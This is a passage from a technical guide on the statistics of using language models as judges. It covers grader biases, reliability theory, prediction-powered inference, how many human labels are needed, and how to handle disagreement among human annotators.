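In Dubois and colleagues' simulated data, alpha was below zero both in the original scores and in the scores simulated from the regression. It rose substantially when they removed the grader effects. Since the grader-by-item terms were also small, they conclude that most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how severely graders scored. The alphas were also more spread out without the grader effects, which they attribute to variation that grader identity had previously explained.

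The lack of a response effect is a serious limitation here, because two graders' simulated scores can agree only through the model, the question and the graders' own habits, not through the quality of a particular answer. In the running example, alpha between the human and judge verdicts is about 0.56. A regression with only grader, model and interaction terms would reproduce all four pass rates, but scores simulated from it would have an alpha of about zero. Dubois and colleagues' example doesn't show the problem because the original alpha was below zero. With real grades, the team should include a response effect and check that the simulated alphas are close to the observed one before removing anything. If the team only wants an interval for alpha, the bootstrap is simpler.

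### Length and pairwise choices

When graders choose between two responses, the outcome is whether they pick the first-listed model. The regression for length bias is

log-odds of choosing the first = β₀ + β₁(pair of models) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × length difference,

where the length difference is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first response minus the number in the second. Each grader has its own slope, β₃, and Dubois and colleagues make the slopes hierarchical to estimate an average length preference as well.

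Suppose the judge's slope is 0.4 per 100 tokens and the human slope is 0.1. If two responses would otherwise be equally likely to win and one is 200 tokens longer, the judge picks the longer one 69% of the time and humans pick it 55% of the time. As before, only the judge's excess over the human preference counts as bias. The regression doesn't measure each response's quality, so a positive slope could partly reflect real merit, although Dubois and colleagues infer from one in the simulated example that the judge prefers longer answers regardless of quality. For the same reason, a team that wants to remove the judge's length bias should predict its choices using the human slope rather than a slope of zero.

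The difference in length also has to vary within each pair of models. If model A's answers were always 200 tokens longer than model B's, the regression could not separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for A. It needs some comparisons in which the two answers are about equally long or B's is longer.

The same regression can detect cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model, a common way of ranking models from pairwise choices, gives each model a single strength and so cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. A regression with a separate effect for each pair doesn't have this constraint, so it could estimate that A beats C only 40% of the time, which would be a cycle. Dubois and colleagues' simulated data contained no cycle.

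A cycle among the estimates may be due to chance. If three models are equally good and the team compares each pair separately, the estimated win rates will form a cycle about a quarter of the time. The team should check how often a cycle appears across posterior draws. The equation above gives humans and the judge the same pair effects, so the team also needs separate pair effects for each grader to find out which graders are inconsistent.

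### Generalisability theory

Educational researchers, who have long faced similar questions about exam markers, use generalisability theory to divide the variation in scores among sources such as markers, questions and occasions. It uses much the same terms as the regressions above but estimates how much each kind of effect varies, rather than its value for a particular grader or question. Researchers can use these estimates to predict how much more precise a study would be with more questions, more judges or repeated grading.

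Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models, using several versions of the judging prompt. The table shows the main sources of uncertainty in the average safety score:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
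| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt's wording | 12.4% |
| Average effect of the prompt's wording | under 0.5% |

Random variation between repeated gradings also contributed less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. As Messing notes, these figures can't be used to tell which judge is right, which requires human labels or known answers.

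Anand used the theory to study comparisons between AI systems. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench and other benchmarks. The most important component for comparisons is the system-by-judge variance, which is large when judges disagree about which systems are better. It corresponds to the grader-by-model terms in the regression for family bias. Asking more questions does not reduce it. With k judges and unlimited questions, the reliability of the systems' scores is

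reliability = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance / k).

A single judge could reach at most 0.60 on MT-Bench, below the conventional threshold of 0.80. When Anand left out three judges that few teams would choose today, the limit rose to 0.798, and it was above 0.80 on the other three sets of questions. The result depends heavily on which judges a study includes.

Anand also reports that, with all nine judges in the analysis, MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach 0.80 with 30 questions. According to the formula, three judges would reach 0.82 with unlimited questions, so most of the 25 are needed because there are so few questions. Pairwise comparison nearly removed the system-by-judge variance in a test of 11 systems, raising the single-judge limit to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

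At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated gradings were exact copies, because the service that relayed requests to the judges had stored the earlier answers and returned them. A team that missed this would wrongly conclude that its judges were almost perfectly self-consistent.

High reliability in this sense means only that the judges agree with each other. If they all overrate the same system, the analysis counts their shared bias as a real difference between systems.

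### Item response theory

Item response theory also comes from educational testing. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, sets the log-odds that a pupil answers a question correctly equal to the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. For judges, response quality replaces ability and grader severity replaces difficulty, as in Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hatefulness ratings.

More flexible versions add discrimination, which measures how strongly a grader's scores depend on quality. The one in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* is

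P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the response's latent quality, a is the discrimination and b is the threshold for score k. A judge with high thresholds is strict. A judge with low discrimination gives good and bad responses similar scores, which a regression with only a severity term would not represent.

The study tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an original prompt and three trivial variations: typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. Each prompt had its own discrimination and thresholds, but each response had the same quality under all four prompts. The study then calculated two measures. Prompt consistency is the relative variation across the prompts in how tightly responses with the same score cluster in quality, and should be below 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and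 should be above 0.70.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries, but not for their coherence, where its prompt consistency was 0.29. When the judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, all seven had marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. More detailed instructions tended to make the judges less sensitive to the prompt's wording, and replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability.

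Judges can meet such standards and still disagree with human ratings. On image tasks, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than on most of the text tasks, but the correlation between judge and human scores was close to zero, and the judges' estimates of quality did not rise steadily with the human score. On text tasks, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5, and the estimates rose with the human score in the examples shown. The study suggests that judges and humans measure the same thing on different scales for text, but perhaps different things for images.

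### Predicting whether a verdict is right

A regression can identify the questions or response lengths on which a judge tends to err, but a team may also want to know whether to trust a single verdict. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies the Rasch model, treating the judge as the pupil and each response as a question. The log-odds that the judge grades a response correctly equal its grading ability minus the response's difficulty. A new response's difficulty is unknown, so the team has to estimate it from the text or from judges' outputs on it.

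In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use features of the text to choose a different panel of judges for each response. Their system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, draws each panel from a pool of ten judges. For each judge, they train a classifier on human-graded examples to predict whether the judge's score will fall within a set distance of the human score. The classifier's inputs include the length, readability and topic of the source text and the response. The system then selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to those predicted to be more reliable.

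The tests covered summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, each scored for groundedness (whether the source supports the content), relevance and completeness. The system had the highest average correlation with human scores on all six combinations of task and criterion. For the groundedness of answers, its Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a fixed panel with weights from a regression, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a simple average of all ten judges. Most of the gain over the simple average therefore came from weighting the judges well, and choosing a new panel for each response added only 0.03.

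Li and colleagues examined three judges more closely on this task, and all three did worse on longer answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as the others on short answers but gave the top score to too many long, poorly supported ones. The longer answers also included more borderline cases, so length may not have caused all of the decline. The system needs human labels for training, and its predictions transferred only partly to new subject areas.

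Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of error without human labels. Their method, SCUR, applies to panels of judges that choose between two answers. It uses the probabilities that judges assign to their verdicts and a latent model related to item response theory:

log-odds of choosing answer A = a × q + b + d + k

Here q is the panel's shared preference on the item, a is how strongly the judge follows it, and b is the judge's general tendency to choose A. The last two terms measure the effect of changing the grading conditions, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric. d is the shift common to all judges, and k is the judge's departure from that shift.

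To assess a verdict, SCUR predicts each judge's choice from the other judges' choices and calculates three warning signs. The panel may have no clear preference, a judge's stated confidence may be low or may not fit the prediction, or the verdict may be sensitive to the grading conditions. SCUR ranks each sign against a reference set as a number z between 0 and 1, then combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

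One very unusual sign can therefore produce a high risk score even if the other two are ordinary. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges chose the same answer, but human voters had preferred the other. The first two signs were ordinary, but sensitivity to the order of the answers was near the top of the reference set, and the risk score was 0.967.

Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks, where the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. When a wrong verdict was paired at random with a right one, SCUR gave the wrong one a higher risk score about 70% of the time (50% would be chance). The best simpler method, which used only the uncertainty in the panel's average probability, did so 67% of the time. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong with SCUR and 17.4% with the simpler method. When each judge had voted the same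 way on both items in a pair, SCUR still gave the wrong verdict a higher risk score 69% of the time, while vote counts could do no better than 50%.

These improvements are modest, and the low-risk half still contained many errors, with an error rate of 19.5% on Chatbot Arena. Some of those errors may reflect individual voters' taste. The two smallest benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are imprecise. Because q represents the panel's consensus and not the truth, SCUR can miss errors that all the judges share. Ba and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide which verdicts people should review first, not to guarantee that the others are right.

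Discarding the risky verdicts can also bias a comparison of models. If a model's bad responses are harder to grade than its good ones, the low-risk half will contain too few bad responses, and the model's pass rate there will be too high even if every remaining verdict is correct.

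## How many human labels are needed, and which responses should get them?

Human grading is the slowest and most expensive part of these methods, so a team should decide in advance how many responses people will grade and which ones. The effective sample size helps with the first decision. It is the number of human labels that would alone give the same precision as the human and judge data together. For PPI++ with the best weight, it is

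effective sample size = labels / [1 − r² × (1 − labels / total)],

where r is the correlation between human and judge scores, and the total counts every response the judge has graded.

Arawjo gives the example of 30 labels among 300 responses, with an r² of 0.4. Those labels are equivalent to 30 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 47, so the judge's scores add the equivalent of about 17 human labels. For model B in the running example, r² is about 0.30, and 200 labels among 1,200 responses are equivalent to 200 / (1 − 0.30 × 5/6), or about 267. Model A has a slightly higher r², 0.375, and its 200 labels are equivalent to about 291.

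Collecting more judge scores soon stops helping. As their number grows, the effective sample size approaches labels / (1 − r²), so with 200 labels, B's effective sample size can't exceed about 290.

### How many labels does it take to detect a gap?

Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance test, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows how many human labels that takes for each model if both pass rates are near 50% and the team has unlimited judge scores.

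| True gap | No judge | r² = 0.3 | r² = 0.6 | r² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 69 | 39 | 20 |
| 10 points | 392 | 275 | 157 | 78 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,099 | 628 | 314 |
| 2 points | 9,811 | 6,868 | 3,924 | 1,962 |

A judge reduces the number of human labels needed by the same proportion whatever the gap between two models' scores. Halving that gap quadruples the number of labels, so a team that wants to separate two models only two points apart needs thousands of them, even with an excellent judge.

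### Rules of thumb from simulations

Arawjo used simulations to find out how good a judge has to be to be worth using. Each simulated study had 1,000 judge scores and a smaller set of human labels. Arawjo measured how often the corrected tests detected a real difference, then calculated how many human labels a study without a judge would need to detect it equally often.

At an r² of 0.4, the judge multiplied the value of the human labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the worst setting. At 0.6, the multiplier was about 2.3. At 0.2, it fell to 1.06 in the worst setting. Arawjo therefore recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In the simulations, an r² of 0.4 corresponded to a kappa of about 0.6, and an r² of 0.2 to a kappa of about 0.43. The judge in the running example falls between the two thresholds for both models.

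The correct r is the Pearson correlation for averages and t-tests, and the Spearman correlation for two-group rank tests. For rank tests, the formula gives an upper limit because the judge's contribution shrinks as the true difference between the groups grows.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, twice the minimum for evalstats. That many labels keep the correction stable but don't guarantee useful power. If each model's 30 labels carry as much information as 47, a pass/fail study would have at least 80% power only for gaps of at least about 29 points. Thirty labels also give an imprecise estimate of r². If the estimate is 0.4, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.65, which includes both of Arawjo's thresholds.

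### When do human labels alone beat a corrected judge?

Lee and colleagues compare two uses of the same human labels. A team can use them to measure the judge's error rates and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, or it can ignore the judge and report the human pass rate. With unlimited judge scores, the variance of the corrected rate is

human-only variance × (1 − r²) / r².

The correction therefore beats the human labels only if r² is above 0.5. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, this requirement is easiest to meet at a pass rate of 50%, and even there both must exceed about 0.854. If both are 0.90, the correction beats the human labels at pass rates between 17% and 83%. For the judge in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, it can't beat them at any pass rate.

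Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes in which one of the two models was Alpaca-13B. None of the judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, was accurate enough to give the correction an advantage, although the stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini passed the threshold when they estimated GPT-4's win rate. They conclude that whether the correction helps depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the judge. A judge that passes the threshold gives the correction an advantage for some range of true win rates, but that range can be narrow.

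This limit does not apply to PPI++, which starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. With the best weight on that adjustment, the estimate's variance is never higher than it would be with the human labels alone.

### The factor-of-two bound

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction, even with the best weight, can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of human labels would.

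They assume that the judge's rate of agreement with the true grade is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. Comparing these two rates is a fair way to compare the models' abilities when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. For example, on yes/no questions with an answer key, a judge that answers the questions itself has an agreement rate equal to its own accuracy.

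The first step of the proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, to show that with pass/fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. PPI++ multiplies the value of the labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²). In the second step, Dorner and colleagues write r² in terms of the model's pass rate, the judge's agreement rate and its specificity, and show that r² can't exceed 0.5 under their assumption. The multiplier therefore can't exceed 2.

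A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model passes 95 of 100 tasks and the judge's verdict is right on 95. If the judge catches all five failures, its five errors are all false alarms, so half of its ten "fail" verdicts are right. If it catches only three failures, it makes two misses and three false alarms, so half of its six "fail" verdicts are right. In both cases, a "fail" verdict raises the chance that a response is bad from 5% to 50%, which is informative but leaves a lot of doubt. With a less accurate judge, fewer than half of the "fail" verdicts would be right. In the best case, where the judge catches all five failures, r² is 0.47 and the multiplier is 1.9.

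The maximum multiplier is even lower if the judge is right only on questions that the evaluated model also gets right. On yes/no questions, the judge then shares all of the model's mistakes, and the multiplier is at most 1.125. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum for PPI++ rises to 4.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible multiplier on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below 2. The multiplier rose when they used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer instead of a pass/fail verdict, but it remained below 2 for the strongest models.

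These experiments used models from 2024, so the exact multipliers are out of date. The theorem still holds because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades. A developer that tests its newest model with an older judge is likely to meet the theorem's assumption if the judge has to solve each task itself. The ceiling may not apply if a marking guide, a reference answer or software test results make judging much easier than doing the task.

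The bound also doesn't apply when the model passes less than half of its tasks, or in the running example, where the judge agrees with humans more often than either model passes. It matters most when nearly all responses are good. In a safety test where 98% of responses are harmless, it covers every judge that agrees with humans 50% to 98% of the time, even one far more capable than the model under test. For every judge the bound covers, r² is at most 0.5, so the Rogan-Gladen correction can't improve on human labels alone.

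### Which responses should people grade?

Choosing a fixed number of responses at random from each model for human labeling keeps any model from getting too few labels. A simple random sample of all models' pooled responses makes PPI valid, but it can spread the labels unevenly. If a team labeled 400 pooled responses from 20 models, each model would get 20 labels on average, but some would probably get only 12 or 13.

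**The same tasks for every model.** When models answer the same tasks, people should grade every model's answer to each task in the sample. Suppose A and B answered the same 1,200 tasks, and their human grades had a correlation of 0.3 across tasks. Grading the same 200 tasks for both models, instead of a separate 200 for each, would reduce the standard error of the gap from 4.8 to 4.0 points using human labels alone. With PPI++, it would fall from 4.1 to 3.5 points if the judge's errors on the two answers were unrelated. Matching tasks therefore reduces the human-only standard error about as much as adding the judge does, without extra labels.

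Dorner and colleagues show how to estimate the gap between two models as precisely as possible by choosing their PPI++ weights together. With more than two models, however, each pair gets its own weights, so a model's score differs slightly from one comparison to the next, and the results may not form a consistent ranking.

**Equal or unequal numbers of good and bad responses.** The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs labels on both good and bad responses, and Lee and colleagues recommend this ratio:

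bad / good = (1 / judge's pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The team first labels a small pilot set, such as ten responses of each kind, to estimate the error rates. In simulations with 200 labels, this rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split. For model B, it would assign about 130 labels to bad responses and 70 to good ones, giving a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 6.1 for an equal split. A simple random sample would give a slightly lower standard error, 5.6 points, because the rule is an approximation meant for judges with high sensitivity and specificity.

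The rule is also awkward to apply, since nobody knows which responses are good until a person has graded them. A set balanced this way no longer reflects the model's true pass rate, so ordinary PPI would be biased.

**More labels where the judge is less reliable.** The team does know the judge's verdicts before people start grading. Humans pass 56% of the B responses that the judge passes, but only 6% of those it fails, so a human label settles more doubt in the first group. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the human labels in it. For B, that means 133 labels for the 576 responses that the judge passes and 67 for the 624 that it fails. The team then weights each group's human pass rate by the group's size:

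0.48 × 56% + 0.52 × 6% = 30%.

This lowers B's standard error only from 2.8 to 2.6 points, but the gain can be much larger when the outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 80% of the harmful responses and 3% of the harmless ones. It flags 454 responses, of which 160 are harmful, and misses the other 40 harmful responses. The table compares three ways to estimate the harmful share with 200 human labels.

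| Method | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels alone | 0.99 points | 200 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 0.85 points | 271 |
| 52 flagged and 148 unflagged responses | 0.59 points | 556 |

The last method more than doubles the value of the labels, although the judge's agreement with humans is below 98%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which, as Dorner and colleagues point out, covers only uniform random sampling. In just over half of such studies, however, the 148 unflagged responses would include no harmful ones, so the estimate would be too low and the usual standard error too small. Calculating an exact confidence interval for each group is safer than relying on that standard error.

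In **active sampling**, the team can give each response its own probability of being labelled by a human, based on the judge's confidence or on disagreement among several judges. This probability should be roughly proportional to the likely size of the judge's error. The analyst then divides each human correction to the judge's score by that probability, as in design-based supervised learning. If the team guesses wrongly about where the errors are, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

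Very small selection probabilities cause a problem because a response with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times if the team selects it. Setting a minimum probability for all responses limits this effect.

### Why the judge needs separate tuning data

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for its judge, each of which would agree with humans on 80% of responses in the long run. On 50 labelled responses, the best prompt could agree with humans about 90% of the time just by luck. If the team kept that prompt and reported its result on the same 50 responses, it would overstate the judge's long-run agreement with humans by about ten percentage points.

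Tuning on the audit labels can also make PPI correct too little. The same problems arise when a team uses the audit labels to choose between judge models, set a pass threshold or pick example grades for the prompt. Arawjo recommends collecting tuning data in a pilot study or splitting it off at random before anyone looks at the results. If the final audit gives an r² below 0.2, the team can report the human labels alone or improve the judge, but it has to test the improved judge on fresh labels.

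### A labelling plan for the running example

Suppose A and B each answer the same 1,200 tasks, and the team can afford about 500 human labels.

1. **Set the target.** The team has no labels yet, so it assumes pass rates near 50% and, from earlier work with a similar judge, an r² of 0.3. With 200 labels per model, it would have 80% power to detect a gap of about 12 points. Because both models answer the same tasks, the true figure may be nearer ten. If a smaller gap would affect the decision, the team needs more labels.
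2. **Tune the judge on other tasks.** The team collects both models' answers to 40 extra tasks, and people grade all 80 answers. It uses 20 tasks to improve the prompt and the other 20 for one final check. Forty labels can't measure r² precisely, but they can reveal a judge that is nearly useless.
3. **Fix the judge and the analysis.** The team records the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. It also writes down how it will calculate the gap, and that it will report the human labels alone if r² falls below 0.2.
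4. **Draw the sample.** A random number generator selects 200 of the 1,200 tasks. Targeting the responses that the judge passes would lower the standard error for independent samples only from 4.1 to 3.9 points, so the team keeps the simpler design.
5. **Grade the responses.** People grade both answers to each selected task, 400 in all, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. The judge grades all 2,400 answers.
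6. **Audit the judge.** For each model, the team compares the judge's pass rate on labelled and unlabelled responses to check the sampling. It then calculates sensitivity, specificity and r² separately for A and B.
7. **Estimate the gap.** The team applies PPI++ to the difference between the two models' scores on each task. If the models' grades have a correlation of 0.3, a typical 95% interval would run from 13 to 27 points. The team reports it with the human-only estimate, the effective sample size and the way it chose the labelled tasks.

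The plan uses 480 human labels, including the 80 for tuning, and gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Without a judge, the same number of labels would cover 240 tasks and give a standard error of 3.7 points. For a single comparison, this improvement barely justifies the labels used to tune the judge. The judge becomes more useful if the team reuses it for later models, which need new audit labels but no further tuning.

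## What can be done when human graders disagree or human labels are missing?

The labelling plan for A and B relied on one person's grade to decide whether a response passes. If three people grade each response, they will sometimes split two to one, and the usual solution is to take the majority grade. How well that works depends on why the graders disagreed.

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake, such as a grader missing an error in a long answer. If each of three people misgrades 10% of responses, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. The majority label then usually matches the grade a careful person would give, and keeping only that label loses little useful information except evidence of which graders make the most mistakes.

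An unclear rubric can make careful people disagree. If it requires an answer to cite a source but doesn't say whether naming a journal is enough, two graders may apply different standards. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) separates ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to show what its author meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no precise definition. In both cases, clarifying the rubric and regrading works better than taking the majority label, which reflects the reading that was more common among the people who graded each response and hides the problem with the rubric. If different people grade different responses, the standard behind the majority label can also change from one response to the next.

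Some responses have more than one defensible grade, even under a clear rubric. For example, people may never agree on whether a joke is offensive. A majority label doesn't record how many people agreed with it, so a response that 51% of people would pass gets the same label as one that everyone would pass.

A team can look for the cause of a disagreement by having graders regrade the disputed responses, first alone and then after discussing the rubric. The first regrade should remove many of the mistakes, and the discussion should expose problems with the rubric. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be a real difference of opinion. In the collection of news summaries described earlier, much of the experts' initial disagreement disappeared in their second round of grading.

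### How mistakes in human labels distort a judge's error rates

Suppose a judge has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and the people who check it misgrade 10% of the good responses and 10% of the bad ones, independently of the judge. The table shows what the team would measure if it treated the human labels as correct.

| Truly good responses | Reference | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
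|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One person | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Majority of three | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10% | One person | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10% | Majority of three | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The third row is the most misleading. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 are good and 900 are bad. One person passes 90 of the good ones and, by mistake, 90 of the bad ones. Of these 180, the judge passes about 86 good responses and four or five bad ones, or 90 in total. Its sensitivity seems to be 0.50, but most of its apparent errors are bad responses that the person passed by mistake.

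Correcting the judge's scores with the human grader's labels makes the estimated pass rate less accurate in this case. The true pass rate is 10%, but the judge passes 14% of the responses and the human grader passes 18%. Both PPI and the Rogan-Gladen estimator would move the estimate from 14% to 18%, because they estimate the pass rate the human grader would give if they graded every response.

Human grading errors distort comparisons between models less. The shrinkage rule applies to people as well as to judges. A person who misgrades 10% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones has a Youden's J of 0.80, which shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 16.

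If human graders and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge's measured accuracy will be too high. For example, when a fluent but wrong answer fools both, the team counts the judge's pass as correct, which inflates its measured specificity. More labels from the same kind of grader would not reveal the problem, but labels from more expert graders might.

### The alternative annotator test

If people disagree, a judge can't match all of them. A fairer standard is whether it represents the group as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this standard into a statistical test. They recommend at least three annotators (the people who label the data) and find that 50 to 100 responses are usually enough. The test has five steps:

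1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each response, calculate how often the omitted annotator's grade matches those of the remaining annotators, and how often the judge's grade does. For numerical scores, the typical distance from their scores replaces the share of matches.
3. Calculate the share of responses on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
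4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

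The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, the judge and the omitted annotator tie on 65, the annotator does better on 20 and the judge does better on 15. Ties count for both, so the annotator's share is 0.85 and the judge's is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference. The judge wins with a margin of 0.2 (p of about 0.006) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p of about 0.20). A judge can therefore pass even if it represents the group slightly less well than a person does.

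Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. When the task was to assess emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the other nine criteria.

A judge can also do well on the test by copying the most common score. In one set of news summaries, people gave 89% the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B was the only judge that gave top scores at a similar rate and the only one that passed on that criterion, but its scores on the dataset as a whole had a correlation of just 0.12 with the human scores.

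Passing justifies using the judge in place of another annotator of the same kind, on the same kind of material, but not comparing models on uncorrected judge scores. The judge that wrongly put model D 4.5 points ahead of the equally good model C misgraded 3% of C's responses and 7.5% of D's. If three people each misgraded 10% of both models' responses at random, the judge would beat all of them, given enough responses. Yet these less accurate graders would compare the models more fairly, because they would pass C and D at the same rate, while the judge would still put D ahead.

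### Replacing one grade at a time

In many datasets, each response has several grades, but different people grade different responses, which rules out the original test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that needs no information about who gave each grade. It draws a random sample of responses with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the judge's grade, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this for hundreds of bootstrap samples. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement lowers alpha by less than 10% of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the drop must be less than 0.04.

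Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With each judge's best prompting method, they passed in 95, though choosing the best method gives each judge several chances to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. No judge passed with the default prompt on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed closely on that dataset (an alpha of 0.90), and replacing one human grade with a judge's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best.

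Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions on one image dataset because its correct labels were known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The permitted loss grows as people agree less, so the test becomes too easy when they hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that graded at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a judge following the larger group usually passed. A team has to test a judge separately on each group's grades to find out whether it represents both groups.

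### When more than one grade is defensible

Both tests use a single grade from each person for each item, so someone who considers two grades reasonable has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this a forced choice and show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that it can lead a team to select the wrong judge.

For example, suppose that out of 100 responses, 60 are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly toxic, and 20 are debatable. When people have to choose, they mark the debatable ones as harmless. Judge X grades all the clear cases correctly but marks the debatable ones as toxic. Judge Y marks the debatable ones as harmless but misses half of the clearly toxic ones.

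| | Agreement with forced choices | Indefensible grades |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80% | 0 |
| Judge Y | 90% | 10 |

A team that selects the judge by agreement would choose Y, although only Y gives grades that nobody could defend.

Guerdan and colleagues instead ask people to select every grade they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. For a yes/no question, the possible sets are "yes", "no" and both. Leaving aside careless errors, the two kinds of rating have a simple relation:

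share who choose "toxic" = share who accept only "toxic" + t × share who accept both,

where t is the probability that someone who accepts both grades picks "toxic" when forced to choose. If 30% accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "harmless", 40% accept both, and t is 0.25, then 40% will choose "toxic". But 70% consider "toxic" a reasonable grade. A rule that filters out any response that at least half of the raters call toxic would keep this response under forced choice and remove it under response sets.

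The team can't tell from the forced choices alone which situation it is in. The same 40% would result if 40% of people accepted only "toxic" and 60% accepted only "harmless". Guerdan and colleagues' full equation also allows for careless errors, but it assumes that t and the error rates are the same for all raters of a response, and raters may differ in how they resolve their doubts.

The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, so the choice of question can matter a great deal.

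Guerdan and colleagues also point out that PPI has the same problem because it takes each human label as given. A team can still use PPI if it first decides how to label debatable responses. For example, it could label a response as toxic when at least half of the raters include "toxic" in their response sets. A cheaper option for yes/no questions is to add a third grade, "maybe", for responses where either answer is reasonable.

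### Inferring the truth from several graders

A team may have grades from several people or judges but no grade it can treat as correct. Latent-class models handle this case by treating the true grade as an unobserved variable. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the true grades and each grader's error rates together:

1. Start with the majority grade for each response.
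2. Treat those grades as correct, and estimate the overall pass rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each response is good, giving more weight to accurate graders.
4. Re-estimate the rates with these probabilities in place of the majority grades, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

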